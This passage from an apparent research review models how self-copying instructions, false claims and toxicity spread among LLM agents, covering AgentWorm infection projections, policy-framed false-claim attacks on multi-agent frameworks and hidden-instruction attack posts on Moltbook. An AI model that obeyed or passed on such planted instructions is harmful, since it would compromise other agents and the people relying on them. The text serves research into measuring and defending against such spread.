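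How fast the content spreads also depends on the model. Most of the experiments used Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the team picked partly because they were relatively susceptible. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to start a chain.

Spread was also much weaker when the content had to travel through other channels. In the team of six coding agents, the planted agent could normally message everyone. When it could message only one teammate, the content seldom spread from that teammate to the others. On a simulated social network, the researchers' usual method produced nothing that spread from post to post. A post could infect one reader, but that reader's own posts were too diluted to infect anyone else. Only a hybrid that used ordinary malware for part of the copying had moderate success. The researchers conclude that such content is a real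 but currently limited risk.

### A projection for 40,000 agents

*AgentWorm* (2026) combined measured infection rates with an SIS model to estimate that self-copying instructions could infect 95% of 40,000 agents running the OpenClaw software. Nobody has observed an outbreak like this. The measured rates came from small, isolated tests of one agent infecting another. Across five language models, the new agent stored the instructions, carried them out and passed them on in 40% to 84% of trials.

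The researchers also followed 90 infection chains for up to five hops, using the most susceptible model. When a fixed copy carried the instructions, chains averaged 4.1 or 4.8 hops, depending on the route. When each agent had to write them out again, the average was 3.0, because the wording became weaker and vaguer along the way.

To extend these tests to a whole population, the researchers assumed a uniform network in which every agent contacts five others per cycle. For the least susceptible model, Kimi-K2.5, 40% of contacts pass on the infection, so an infected agent causes 5 × 0.4 = 2 new infections per cycle at first. The paper's charts label this number R0, but it is a per-cycle transmission rate, because an infection can last for many cycles.

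The researchers then converted the changes per cycle into continuous rates. If two new infections join each existing one, the total triples, which corresponds to a rate of ln 3 = 1.10. If 5% of infected agents recover per cycle, the recovery rate is −ln 0.95 = 0.051. The infected share settles where new infections balance recoveries:

1 − 0.051/1.10 = 95%

If half of the infected agents recover each cycle, the recovery rate is −ln 0.5 = 0.69, and the infected share settles at 1 − 0.69/1.10 = 37%.

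Changing one assumption at a time shows which of these results is sturdier.

| Calculation | 5% recovery per cycle | 50% recovery per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| As projected | 95% | 37% |
| Success on the first attempt only (22%) | 93% | 7% |
| One contact per cycle instead of five | 85% | Dies out |
| Round-by-round equation used by Xie and colleagues | 95% | 60% |

The second row is relevant because the 40% success rate is based on up to three attempts per target, which might not all fit into one cycle. The last row keeps the original contacts and success rate but treats infection and recovery as happening once per round.

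With 5% recovery, the infected share stays high in every row because infections last long enough for even a modestly infectious agent to infect several others. The high equilibrium therefore depends as much on the assumed recovery rate as on the measured success rate. With 50% recovery, the outcome could range from the infection dying out to most agents being infected, depending on details the tests did not measure.

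The projection for the most susceptible model comes close to equilibrium within seven or eight cycles. A cycle is the time an agent takes to contact five others. Real agents may take very different times to do this, so cycles can't be converted into days or weeks.

The researchers expect real spread to be slower and less successful at each hop. Other messages would compete for agents' attention, people might notice odd requests, and operators use different settings. In a uniform network, every infected agent also has the same number of contacts, but in the file-sharing runs more than half of the infected agents infected no one. If contacts in a real network are that uneven, many outbreaks would end after one or two infections, even at the average success rate the projection assumes.

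## How well do fitted epidemic models match what agents do?

Fitted epidemic models usually match the average course of an outbreak among agents to within a few percentage points. Researchers mostly chose the model's rates to match the same outbreak, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Baumann and Starnini came closest to a real forecast. They measured how single agents respond to a post and used the results to predict how it would spread among 1,000 agents. The predictions were good only when they accounted for how many contacts each agent had.

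### Fitting, predicting and projecting

Papers often conflate fitting, predicting and projecting. Fitting means choosing p and γ so that the model's curve lies close to an observed one. Predicting means fixing those values and comparing the model with runs or networks that were not used to choose them. Projecting means applying the model to a much larger population, usually with no data to check the result against. The *AgentWorm* estimate for 40,000 agents was a projection from tests of one agent infecting another.

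A model can fit the data and still fail the other two tests. In the earlier example with 1,000 agents, the SIR and SIS models gave almost the same counts for the first five rounds, so either model would fit those counts, even though the content eventually dies out in the SIR model and persists in the SIS model.

Observing an outbreak for longer doesn't always reveal its infection and recovery rates. In *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents*, alarm spread through a simulated crowd, and the alarmed share levelled off above zero, as it does in an SIS model with R0 above 1. In the model, that level is 1 − γ/β, so it depends only on the ratio of the recovery rate γ to the infection rate β. Half the agents end up infected whether β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 or β = 0.04 and γ = 0.02, but the second outbreak takes about ten times as long, so only the early rise distinguishes the two.

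### A codeword among five agents

Xie and colleagues fitted their network model to the spread of the random codeword described earlier. They ran five agents for five rounds, 20 times on each of four networks, and searched for the p and γ that best fit the average infected share. The last column below shows the square root of their mean squared error, roughly how far the model was from the data in a typical round.

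| Network | Fitted p | Fitted γ | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 3 points |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 7 points |
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 3 points |
| Fully connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 points |

These errors are about as small as they could be, because chance alone would shift an infected share near 50% by about five points even if all 100 agents in 20 runs were independent.

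However, the test is easy to pass. The researchers used the first round to set the model's starting point, which left four points to fit with two adjustable parameters. Across those four points, the infected share rises and then flattens near its maximum, a simple pattern that many formulas can match. The researchers tried one alternative, in which the chance of infection is 1 − e^(−p × number of infected neighbours), and it fit almost as well on the fully connected network.

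The alternative did much worse on the chain, with a typical error of 13 points, and the researchers took this as a reason to prefer their own formula. But the error may be due to their capping p at 1. An agent in a chain reads only one other agent, so with this cap the alternative formula can't give it more than a 63% chance of infection per round (1 − e^(−1)). Matching the codeword's spread required about 92%. Without the cap, the two formulas might have fitted about equally well.

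The model also gave every agent the same initial chance of being infected, equal to the average after the first round. But in a chain, the first agent has the codeword from the beginning, and the last can't have it until the others have passed it on. The first agent also reads no other agents, so its chance of infection in the model can never rise above that initial average. The fitted p may be too high because it compensates for this.

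### A transmission probability that changes with the network

The fitted values are more informative than the errors. Xie and colleagues argue that their formula separates the agents' susceptibility, measured by p, from the exposure the network gives them, measured by the matrix A. But the fitted p was two and a half times as high in the chain as in the fully connected network. If the formula separated the two, p should have been about the same on all four networks, since the codeword test was the same.

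The team fitted the model to each network separately and did not use the fit from one to predict spread in another, but we can calculate what it would have predicted. Suppose one agent in five is infected at first and all five read one another. With the fully connected network's own p of 0.37, the model predicts that 41% will be infected after one round and 68% after two. With the chain's p of 0.92, it predicts 64% and 97%. A model calibrated on a chain would therefore badly overestimate how fast the codeword spreads in a group chat.

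Divided attention could explain part of the difference. An agent in the chain reads one message per round, while an agent in the fully connected network reads four. If the second agent split its attention equally among the four messages, a p of 0.92 would fall to 0.23. The fitted value of 0.37 lies between 0.23 and the 0.92 expected without dilution.

Whatever the cause, p applies to a particular combination of codeword, model and network, which matters when projecting to larger networks. At p = 0.37, the first infected agent in a group chat of 100 would infect about 37 others in the first round. If p fell in proportion to the number of messages each agent reads, that agent would infect about 1.5. We can't tell from a test with five agents which estimate is closer.

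The same model fitted false claims less well. Its typical error was 17 points on logs of attacks on six agent systems, where the claims came inside realistic tasks. The error ranged from 1 point for LangChain, which is arranged as a chain, to 22 points for CrewAI, which is arranged as a star. MetaGPT is also a chain, but its fitted rate p was 0.59, compared with 0.99 for LangChain, so the software and the agents' roles matter as well as the graph.

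The recovery probability, γ, is even less certain. The researchers fitted the undefended AutoGen system, a fully connected group of four agents, twice. One fit to attack logs gave p = 0.363 and γ = 0.002, and another gave p = 0.26 and γ = 0.10. The ratio that replaces R0, p·ρ(A)/γ, is about 540 for the first fit and 8 for the second. Both are far above 1, so the claim should spread under either fit, but the ratios differ too much to show how much correction would stop it.

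### Two sharing rates for conflict news

A larger experiment tests the SI model better, although it used news rather than harmful content as such. In *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents*, Tian, Mohler and colleagues (2026) simulated 128 GPT-3.5 Turbo agents, each linked at random to five others. They gave the agents 32 personalities, one for each combination of high and low on five standard traits, such as openness and extraversion. One agent then received a report of a real event in the Philippines, either a peaceful protest or a violent attack, and agreed to share it.

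The researchers ran each of ten events five times, with 15 rounds per run. In each round, every agent that had not yet shared the report decided whether to share it, once for each neighbour that had. An agent that shared it stayed "engaged" for the rest of the run, so the proportion of engaged agents could not fall.

They also asked each personality separately about 50 events, ten times per event. A statistical test sorted the personalities into two groups, one that shared 5.3% of the time on average and one that shared 81.5% of the time. This led to an SI model with two transmission probabilities. Let u₁ and u₂ be the shares of the population that are in each group and have not yet shared, and let x be the share that has. Then

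du₁/dt = −5p₁u₁x

du₂/dt = −5p₂u₂x

and x rises by whatever u₁ and u₂ lose. The 5 is the number of neighbours.

The best fit had p₁ = 0.013 and p₂ = 0.285. Its typical error was 2.2 percentage points overall, 1.0 for peaceful events and 3.7 for violent ones. This is impressive for a model that replaces 32 personalities and a network with two numbers. Tian and colleagues conclude that such models may help to forecast how information spreads. But they reported no test on runs left out of the fit, so they haven't yet shown that the model can forecast a curve it wasn't fitted to.

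In their other models, they estimated the chance of sharing from individual decisions and then simulated the whole network, without fitting the curve directly. These models suggest how much of the accuracy came from direct fitting.

| Model | Fitted to | Error, all events | Peaceful | Violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI with two rates | The engagement curve | 2.2 points | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 32 personalities | Individual decisions | 4.1 points | 3.7 | 6.4 |
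| Two groups | Individual decisions | 13.9 points | 8.6 | 20.7 |

The first and last rows divide the agents into the same two groups, but the error is six times as large when the rates come from the agents' decisions. Sorting the personalities into two groups evidently loses important information, and fitting the SI model's rates hides that loss.

Those rates are also lower than the chances of sharing that the researchers measured, by a factor of about four in the reluctant group and three in the willing one. Some of the gap arises because a chance per round is not the same as a rate in continuous time. Some of the rest arises because an engaged agent can't convert the neighbour that sent it the news, so that exposure is wasted. A fitted p is therefore an effective rate for a whole simulation, not the chance that one message persuades one agent.

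Agents could not stop being engaged, so the data contained no recoveries from which to estimate γ, the recovery rate in an SIR or SIS model. The SI model's success therefore does not show whether agents would lose interest if they could.

The model also predicts that every agent eventually shares the news, but this is untested. The curve flattened between 80% and 90%, and at the fitted rate, half of the remaining reluctant agents would take roughly 13 more rounds to share it. A model in which some agents never share would produce much the same curve over the 15 rounds that the researchers ran.

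### Predicting cascades from single agents

Baumann and Starnini predicted how posts would spread without fitting their model to any simulated cascades. They asked a single Mistral 7B agent whether it would share a political post that m of its k contacts had shared, for every useful combination of m and k. They then put those answers into a theory of cascades on networks and compared the predictions with full simulations, in which a language model made every decision for 1,000 agents.

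The theory predicted whether each post would take off and how many initial sharers it would need. A post's tipping point is the fraction of agents that must share it at the start for it to reach at least half the population. The table gives the lowest and highest tipping points among the four posts.

| Network | Predicted | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Random, about five contacts each | 5.8% to 21.1% | 5.9% to 20.6% |
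| With hubs, about six contacts each | 4.4% to 13.3% | 5.6% to 14.7% |

The predictions for the random network were almost exact. Those for the network with hubs were too low by 12 to 14 agents in 1,000, which the researchers attribute to the finite population. The largest relative error was in a sparse network with two contacts per agent, where the predicted tipping point for the post on gun rights was 1.6% and the simulated one was about 3%.

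Baumann and Starnini say they expected this success. Their agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, and the simulations used the same prompt as the measurements. Each agent in a network was therefore in a situation that the researchers had already measured 200 times. The experiment confirms that the theory adds up individual decisions correctly, but it didn't test whether measurements of an isolated agent would still hold for one that remembers earlier conversations or reads its contacts' arguments.

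Even so, the post calling for the police to be defunded spread slightly more easily than the measurements implied, as did the post calling for limits on migration, though to a lesser extent. Each combination was queried 200 times, which may have been too few to detect small chances of sharing. An agent with a 0.5% chance of sharing would give no positive answers in 37% of sets of 200 queries, but such chances can add up when hundreds of agents each decide several times.

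When the researchers ignored how many contacts each agent had and gave every agent the average response, the predicted final reach was wrong by 14 percentage points on average. On the network with hubs, the model using the average response predicted that every post would take off from 1% of agents or fewer, but the true figure was several times higher. This happened because the average gave each number of contacts equal weight, regardless of how many agents had it. Agents with ten or more contacts were only 11% of all agents but made up 94% of the average, and they share a post when a smaller fraction of their contacts has shared it.

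Weighting the average by the number of agents reduced the error to 9 points, and weighting it by how often a cascade reaches each kind of agent reduced it to 8. The error disappeared only in networks where all agents had the same number of contacts, and it grew as the numbers of contacts became more unequal. It also varied between posts on the same network, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction afterwards.

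A standard epidemic model is even cruder, because it has a single p for each post. No single value could describe the police post. An agent shared it 69% of the time when one of its two contacts had shared it, but only 23% of the time when one of three had.

The reproduction number (R0) can also mislead. In the sparse network, a new sharer of the gun post caused an average of 0.79 further shares among neighbours with no other sharing contact. Because this is below 1, an ordinary epidemic model would predict that the post fades after reaching a small minority. But in the theory, 16 initial sharers were enough for the post to reach most of the agents. Agents that declined at first reconsidered when a second or third contact shared the post, and R0 leaves out those later exposures.

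The study covers one language model, one prompt and four political posts, and its agents could not take back a share. Repeating the measurement for toxic replies or false claims would take many runs, because the number of combinations to test grows with the square of the largest number of contacts.

### Larger populations

Itkin (2026) argues in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* that whether a model becomes more accurate as the population grows depends on what each agent sees. He replaced the agents in eight published simulations with simple rules fitted to language models' answers, mostly DeepSeek's, and studied how the error of an averaged agent changes with the number of agents. The main test simulated an economy in which agents decide how much to work and spend. It did not involve harmful content.

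If all agents respond to the same signal, such as one trending feed, the error is only random noise and shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but if they respond to their own neighbours, the error can stay the same or grow as N increases.

Suppose an agent adopts a claim with probability x², where x is the share of its neighbours that repeat it. Half the agents see 10% of their neighbours repeating the claim, and the other half see 90%. The average is 50%, so a model that uses only this average predicts that 25% of agents will adopt the claim. But 1% of the first half and 81% of the second half will adopt it, which is 41% of all agents. This 16-point gap does not depend on the number of agents.

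For agents that each see a slightly different version of the same signal, Itkin calculated how large a population has to be before growth stops helping. Let b be the lasting gap of the kind just described, and let v be the variance in how far individual agents' responses depart from the average agent's. Random noise has a variance of v/N, so it falls to the size of the gap when

N = v/b²

This was about 25,000 agents for spending decisions, where the response was almost a straight line, and 29 for work decisions, where it was strongly curved. As the theory implied, the error for work decisions stayed flat from 100 agents to 3,200.

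Adoption curves for doubtful claims are S-shaped, and agents in most real systems see only part of a network. Both facts suggest that the spread of harmful content is among the harder cases to project. An SIR model with random mixing is the easiest to scale up because it ignores differences in what agents see.

Some evidence suggests that projection works when agents actually mix at random. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) used equations for an infinitely large population to study which of two words agents would settle on. In nearly every case, the equations led to agreement on a single word. The exceptions included two pairs of words in large populations running Llama, and agents in direct simulations of finite populations also failed to agree on those pairs. These word choices are harmless, and we don't yet know whether toxic or false content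 is as predictable.

### Agents as stand-ins for people

Some researchers use agents to study how harmful content spreads among people. An epidemic model fitted to the agents could predict their behavior perfectly and still be wrong about people, if the agents don't behave as people would.

*Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* compared simulated agents with real reposts of four posts on Bluesky, a social network, in early 2026. Three were hateful, attacking trans people, Muslims and diversity programmes, and each had between 2,200 and 3,000 reposters. The fourth, a harmless post about entertainment, had about 3,900.

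The study ran a simple contagion model on posts shared by people rather than language-model agents. For each post, the model started from the original author and spread along follower links among the people who had reposted it. Even when every exposure succeeded (p = 1), it reached only 8–24% of the people who had reposted the hateful posts, compared with 87% for the harmless post. Most reposters of the hateful posts therefore had no chain of follower links leading back to the author through other reposters. They must have found the posts some other way, and the study suggests that they saw them in Bluesky's algorithmic feeds.

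No value of p could fix this, because the problem was in the communication graph. A researcher who knew only the total number of reposts might have fitted a high transmission probability on a denser, imaginary network and concluded that the model worked.

The missing links also affect the apparent shape of the cascades. The study assigned reposters to the author whenever they followed no earlier reposter, so people who found the post through a feed count as direct reposters. By this count, 84–93% of people in the reconstructed hateful cascades reposted directly from the author, compared with 26% in the harmless one.

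The agents ran GPT-4o mini and had profiles based on real users and information about their neighbourhood in the network. The study compared them with simple probability rules and with cut-down versions of the agents, and averaged the errors over the three hateful posts.

| What the model had to reproduce | Error of the full agents | Smallest error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reposters hostile to the target | 1.00 | 0.33, agents without individual profiles |
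| Tendency to repost from users with a similar history of toxicity | 0.079 | 0.014, a rule based on that history |
| Shape of the cascade | 0.73 | 0.57, agents without individual profiles |
| Spread into other communities | 1.89 | 1.43, agents without neighbourhood information |

The full agents were not the best at reproducing any of the four. Their advantage was that they read the post, so they produced a hostile audience for the hateful posts and none for the harmless one, which a rule that ignores the text can't do. The study argues that full agents are useful when researchers don't know in advance what drives the spread, and that simpler models are better when they do. This seems fair, though three posts is a very small sample. In the same study, three more hateful posts with more explicit language spread through longer chains and attracted much more opposition.

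In the study, agents first played a user and decided whether to repost. Safety training led them to refuse, and they spread the harmless post far more than the hateful ones. They were then asked to predict the probability that such a user would repost, which worked better. This change is sensible for research on people, but the predictions are misleading if we want to know how agents themselves would treat hate speech. The refusals are the relevant result for that question.

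Earlier research found that false news spreads faster than true news among people. *MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network that began with 50 agents and gave them news posts, a tenth of which were false. Without fact-checking, the false posts did not spread faster than the true ones with any of the three models tested. The averages below are the total likes, shares and comments for each kind of post, divided by the number of posts of that kind.

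| Model | Reactions per true post | Reactions per false post |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.1 | 3.5 |

The researchers suggest that the agents skipped claims they were unsure of and that safety training made them reluctant to share doubtful material. Both explanations are plausible, but the true and false posts also differed in other ways. The false posts came from a database of widespread misinformation, while the researchers favoured popular, non-political articles for the true ones. A preference for avoiding politics could have produced the same gap.

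In a separate test, Liu and colleagues showed 30 posts to 204 people and to 204 GPT-4o agents with matching profiles. The average numbers of likes and comments did not differ significantly, and people shared slightly more than the agents did. This supports using agents as stand-ins for people less than it appears to, because two groups can share equally often and still choose different posts, and misinformation research needs to know which posts they choose.

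False claims can have a high p among agents, even though the agents in *MOSAIC* were cautious about false news. In the attacks studied by Xie and colleagues, a bare false claim rarely survived to the final result, but when the attacker presented it as company policy, it survived in at least 85% of tasks in five of the six systems. The news posts in *MOSAIC* were not written to persuade a language model, so transmission probabilities estimated from them would be far too low for claims that were.

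## What has been observed on social networks of AI agents?

On social networks of AI agents, replies to hostile and negative posts are more often hostile and negative than replies to other posts. Most replies are still harmless and few get replies of their own, so harmful content rarely travels far along a thread. It is harder to tell how much of this pattern is contagion, because nobody controlled what these agents read. In the paired Reddit experiment, by contrast, only the opening reply differed between the two runs.

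### Chirper.ai and Moltbook

Chirper.ai opened in 2023. Its human users describe a character, and a language model then plays it, posting, commenting, liking and following without further help. Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, works like Reddit, except that people are only supposed to watch. Its agents typically run on OpenClaw, software for personal assistants. According to Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues in *Form Without Function* (2026), OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default, and the agent then works through a checklist fetched from Moltbook's server, in which it checks the feed and may comment on a post or write one.

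People steered some of what these agents wrote. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, recounts that a security flaw let people post directly as any agent, and that about 17,000 human accounts controlled Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents. An agent that follows a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any moment, so Li looked for human involvement by dividing the standard deviation of each agent's posting intervals by their mean. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li treats as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li treats as a sign of human influence. None of the six themes Li traced, which included the founding of a religion and manifestos against humanity, started with a clearly autonomous agent.

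The 54.8% figure is probably too high. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts at random only a tenth of the time would score √(1 − 0.1) = 0.95 without any human involvement, and one long outage could raise that score above 1. But irregular agents were the first to return after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, so the timing does seem to be related to human attention.

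If an agent writes something hostile because a person told it to, it counts in an epidemic model as a new case from outside the network. A model that includes only transmission between agents would wrongly attribute the hostility to whatever the agent had last read.

### Toxic replies on Chirper.ai

Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026), in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, tested whether agents on Chirper.ai pick up toxic language from posts. They collected about 10.4 million posts and comments by some 75,000 agents and kept the roughly 8 million in English. The platform doesn't record what an agent has read, so they counted an agent as exposed to a post only if it commented on it, and treated the comment as the agent's response. They classified a text as toxic if its Detoxify score was in the top 10%. The findings were the same with a fixed cutoff of 0.5.

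Most toxic comments were replies to toxic posts, though a substantial number were replies to civil ones. Agents were significantly more likely to have written a toxic comment after replying to a given number of toxic posts than after replying to the same number of non-toxic posts. The degree of toxicity made little further difference. Posts in the top 5% for toxicity did not have a significantly greater effect than those in the next 5%.

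The researchers also conclude that repeated exposure makes agents more likely to respond toxically, but the evidence for this is weak. They plotted the probability that an agent had produced at least one toxic response after answering n posts. This probability is cumulative, so it cannot fall as n grows, and it rose for non-toxic posts as well as toxic ones.

A better test would look only at agents that have not yet been toxic and ask how likely their next comment is to be the first toxic one. If F(n) is the share of agents that have written a toxic comment by their nth, that chance is

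h(n) = [F(n) − F(n−1)] / [1 − F(n−1)]

Suppose F is 0.20, 0.36 and 0.49 after one, two and three comments. The cumulative share more than doubles even though h stays at 0.20, so the increase in F doesn't show that earlier exposure had an effect. If repeated exposure made agents more susceptible, h would tend to rise, but it could still stay flat or fall because the most easily provoked agents leave the group first. The cumulative curve therefore doesn't show whether the tenth toxic post is more dangerous to an agent than the first.

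The same problem affects the study's most practical claim, that monitoring exposure could give early warning of toxic behaviour. Standard classifiers used the number of toxic posts an agent had answered to predict whether it had ever written a toxic comment. They were right for 87% of agents, compared with 61% for guessing "yes" every time. But agents that comment more tend to answer more toxic posts and also have more chances to write a toxic comment. The number of toxic comments an agent wrote had a correlation of 0.749 with the number of toxic posts it answered and 0.745 with the number of non-toxic ones, so much of the prediction may come from how active the agent is.

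Coppolillo and colleagues then tried to separate agents that react to toxicity from agents that produce it unprovoked. They calculated two rates for each agent:

influence-driven rate = toxic comments on toxic posts / toxic posts answered

spontaneous rate = toxic comments on non-toxic posts / all toxic comments

The influence-driven rate is the closest the study comes to a transmission probability p. Its correlation with the spontaneous rate was −0.814, which the researchers interpret as evidence of two kinds of agent. Some of that correlation is built into the formulas. An agent with a single toxic comment must have a spontaneous rate of 0 if it was answering a toxic post, and an influence-driven rate of 0 if it wasn't. For any agent, toxic comments on toxic posts raise the influence-driven rate and lower the spontaneous rate, so the correlation would be negative even if agents did not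 fall into two kinds.

About 68% of the agents with toxic responses had no explicit instruction to be toxic in their character descriptions, according to a classification by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Explicit instructions therefore don't explain the toxicity of most of these agents, but a description can make an agent abrasive without telling it to be abusive, for example by casting it as somebody's bitter rival. The rates may also not carry over to newer agents, because two older models wrote most of the platform's content. Nous-Capybara, an open model, wrote 48% and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 35%.

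### Do toxic agents follow one another?

*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, the second study of the platform, labelled 31% of agents toxic because they had shared at least one toxic post. Moderately toxic agents wrote most of the toxic posts, rather than a few extreme ones, as in comparable research on people. About 80% of toxic agents got slightly more engagement on their civil posts than on their toxic ones. The other 20% got far more on their toxic posts, which could make them superspreaders if their readers respond with toxic posts too.

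If toxicity spread along follower links, toxic agents should tend to follow one another. The study measured this tendency with the assortativity coefficient, which is 0 if agents follow others without regard to toxicity and 1 if toxic agents follow only toxic agents and non-toxic agents follow only non-toxic ones. The coefficient was 0.064 for the agent network, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 for two networks of human users. When the study included only agents with at least four toxic posts and agents with none, the coefficient rose to 0.100, compared with 0.200 and 0.228 for people.

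This weak clustering is evidence against contagion only if agents read posts from the agents they follow. Coppolillo and colleagues first assumed that each agent saw everything posted by the agents it followed, and found no meaningful correlation between this assumed exposure and what agents liked or commented on. The follower network may therefore be the wrong place to look for evidence for or against contagion.

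### Conflict and negativity on Moltbook

Two large studies of Moltbook reached different conclusions, but they measured different things. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents over the site's first month and concluded that conflict is contagious. It used a language model to label conflict, meaning open antagonism towards another agent. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) classified almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments from January to May as negative, neutral or positive, and concluded that replies mostly neutralise negativity. Negative sentiment is much broader than conflict, since it includes posts such as one lamenting a failed project.

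| What the researchers counted | After a hostile or negative text | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Comments showing conflict, by type of post | 13.7% | 3.6% |
| Later comments showing conflict, by type of early comment | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Replies with negative sentiment, by type of parent | 29.7% | 17.4% (neutral parent) |

The results are compatible because, in every row, the harmful response is much more common after a harmful text but is still the minority response. Feng and colleagues also found that most hostile comments got no reply, and the rest got mostly neutral replies.

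However, "neutralisation" is a misleading name for what Ben chaabane and colleagues observed, because neutral replies are common on Moltbook in general. They made up 53.4% of replies to negative texts and 55.6% of replies to neutral ones. When the researchers randomly shuffled which replies went with which texts, 53.7% of the replies to negative texts were neutral. Compared with the shuffled data, the share of negative replies to negative texts was 10 percentage points higher, and the share of positive replies was 10 points lower. Replies deeper in a thread were more often neutral than first replies because fewer were positive, while the negative share stayed at about 20%.

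Negative posts also received more comments, an average of 1.54 each, compared with 0.43 for neutral posts. Multiplying these averages by the share of comments that were negative gives roughly 1.54 × 0.297 = 0.46 negative comments per negative post and 0.43 × 0.174 = 0.07 per neutral post, a sixfold difference. Most of this difference comes from the number of comments, which was 3.6 times as high for negative posts, while each comment was only 1.7 times as likely to be negative. In an epidemic model, the larger effect would therefore be on the contact rate rather than the transmission probability p.

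A similar calculation suggests why negativity doesn't spread far. Only 189,441 of the comments were later replies, or about 0.13 per comment. If 30% of the replies to a negative comment are negative, each negative comment leads to about 0.04 more on average. Even if negative comments attracted 3.6 times as many replies as the average comment, that number would be 0.14, far below the threshold of 1. The estimate overstates contagion by counting replies that would have been negative anyway, but understates it by leaving out agents that read something negative and then start a negative thread of their own.

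Evidence on that last possibility is mixed. Ben chaabane and colleagues found that the average sentiment of a day's posts correlated at 0.55 with that of the same day's comments and at 0.54 with that of the next day's comments. They take this as a sign that negativity carries over little from day to day, because delayed contagion should have made the next-day correlation stronger. But that test is demanding, since contagion that worked partly within the day and partly overnight might not produce a stronger next-day correlation. A slow drift in mood for some other reason might not either.

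In the data, sentiment also recovered slowly after unusually negative days. Sentiment scores run from −1 to 1 and averaged 0.011 over the whole period. On the most negative tenth of days, the average post scored −0.079. Three days later the average had risen only to −0.071, less than a tenth of the way back to the overall average. Contagion could have kept posts negative for days, but so could a lasting change in what agents were posting about.

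Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, used pattern matching to search 137,485 posts from nine days for hidden instructions, manipulation and similar attacks that could spread unsafe behaviour. Attack posts got 8.0 comments on average, compared with 3.8 for ordinary posts. Of the responses to attack posts, 4.9% complied, 7.5% warned against the attack and 17% discussed it as an interesting philosophical question. At those rates, an attack post would get about 0.4 compliant replies on average. A compliant reply does not necessarily mean an infection, however, because an agent may agree in words without acting on the instruction or passing it on.

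### Contagion or similarity?

Toxic posts can receive a higher share of toxic replies than civil posts even when no agent influences another. Suppose abrasive agents write a toxic reply 30% of the time and polite agents 2% of the time, regardless of the post they are answering. If abrasive agents write 80% of the replies to toxic posts and 20% of the replies to civil posts, then 24.4% of replies to toxic posts will be toxic, compared with 7.6% of replies to civil posts. The ratio is 3.2, not far below the 3.8 that Feng and colleagues found for conflict after hostile posts.

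Homophily is the tendency of similar individuals to connect. Researchers can't directly adjust for a shared trait that they can't observe. The simulations in *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily* (2026) vary the strength of contagion and of hidden similarity separately, to study when a statistical analysis can still identify contagion.

Homophily is a serious concern on Chirper.ai, where agents were 1.9 times as likely to follow an agent that already posted similar content as to follow one at random. It may matter less on Moltbook, where Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile, which suggests that agents there are not very selective about where they post. A shared topic could still produce the same pattern if an inflammatory subject provokes several agents separately, as in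 the simulated threads about abortion.

Changes over time can help to separate influence from prior similarity, since influence should make linked agents more alike after they connect. In the second Chirper study, the similarity between agents and their neighbours grew about sixfold over a year of being connected, even among agents without a character description. This is the best evidence of influence on the platform, although it concerns post content in general, not toxicity. It would be more convincing alongside the same measurement for unlinked agents, because agents' writing may have been converging across the whole platform. Posts also became easier for an AI-text detector to recognise as machine-written over time, which suggests such a convergence. The study presents its findings as descriptive, not causal.

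The same study allows a rough comparison of how well prompts and neighbours predict an agent's opinions. A model given only the character description in an agent's initial prompt predicted whether the agent was for or against humans with an F1 score of 80 out of 100 (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms). Adding the neighbours' posts and opinions raised the score to 83. For political leaning, it rose from 64 to 69. Neighbours therefore added some information, but much less than the initial prompt provided, and homophily could account for part of the improvement.

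Agents on Moltbook share a prompt by design, because they all fetch the same checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old versions of the site's instruction files and found six changes in 40 days. Changes to hard limits altered the agents' behaviour immediately, and a redesign of the checklist in March halved the number of daily posts. If a new checklist encouraged argument, conflict would rise across the site, and the rise could look like an outbreak. The order in which agents changed would distinguish the two. Contagion should start with a few agents and reach their readers first, while a new checklist reaches every active agent within about half an hour, regardless of what its neighbours are doing.

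Operators who run many accounts can also cause sudden waves. On 9 February, 96% of the posts in Feng and colleagues' data were near-identical commands for creating a digital token called mbc-20. These posts were mostly a nuisance, but they show that a burst of copied messages can closely resemble self-copying content. In their earlier sample, Zhang and colleagues found one operation that had posted the same token command 2,411 times under 136 agent names. An epidemic model would count these agents as 136 infections, although one person running a script may have controlled them all. About 14% of the agents in that sample showed some sign of coordination, such as numbered names or matching hours of activity.

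A change in the make-up of the population can look like contagion. Zhang and colleagues report that average sentiment on Moltbook fell from 0.62 to about 0.10 within 48 hours. Over the same week, the site grew from 149 agents to more than 27,000. Newcomers with less positive posts could have lowered the average even if the early agents' sentiment did not change. A researcher could check this by tracking only the agents that were there at the start.

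### Why follower links are a poor contact graph

On a human social network, follower links approximate the communication graph reasonably well because much of a user's feed comes from the people they follow. Agents on Moltbook, however, mostly broadcast to whichever agents are active at the time. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents occurred when one of them discovered a new post, rather than through mentions, direct messages or popular threads.

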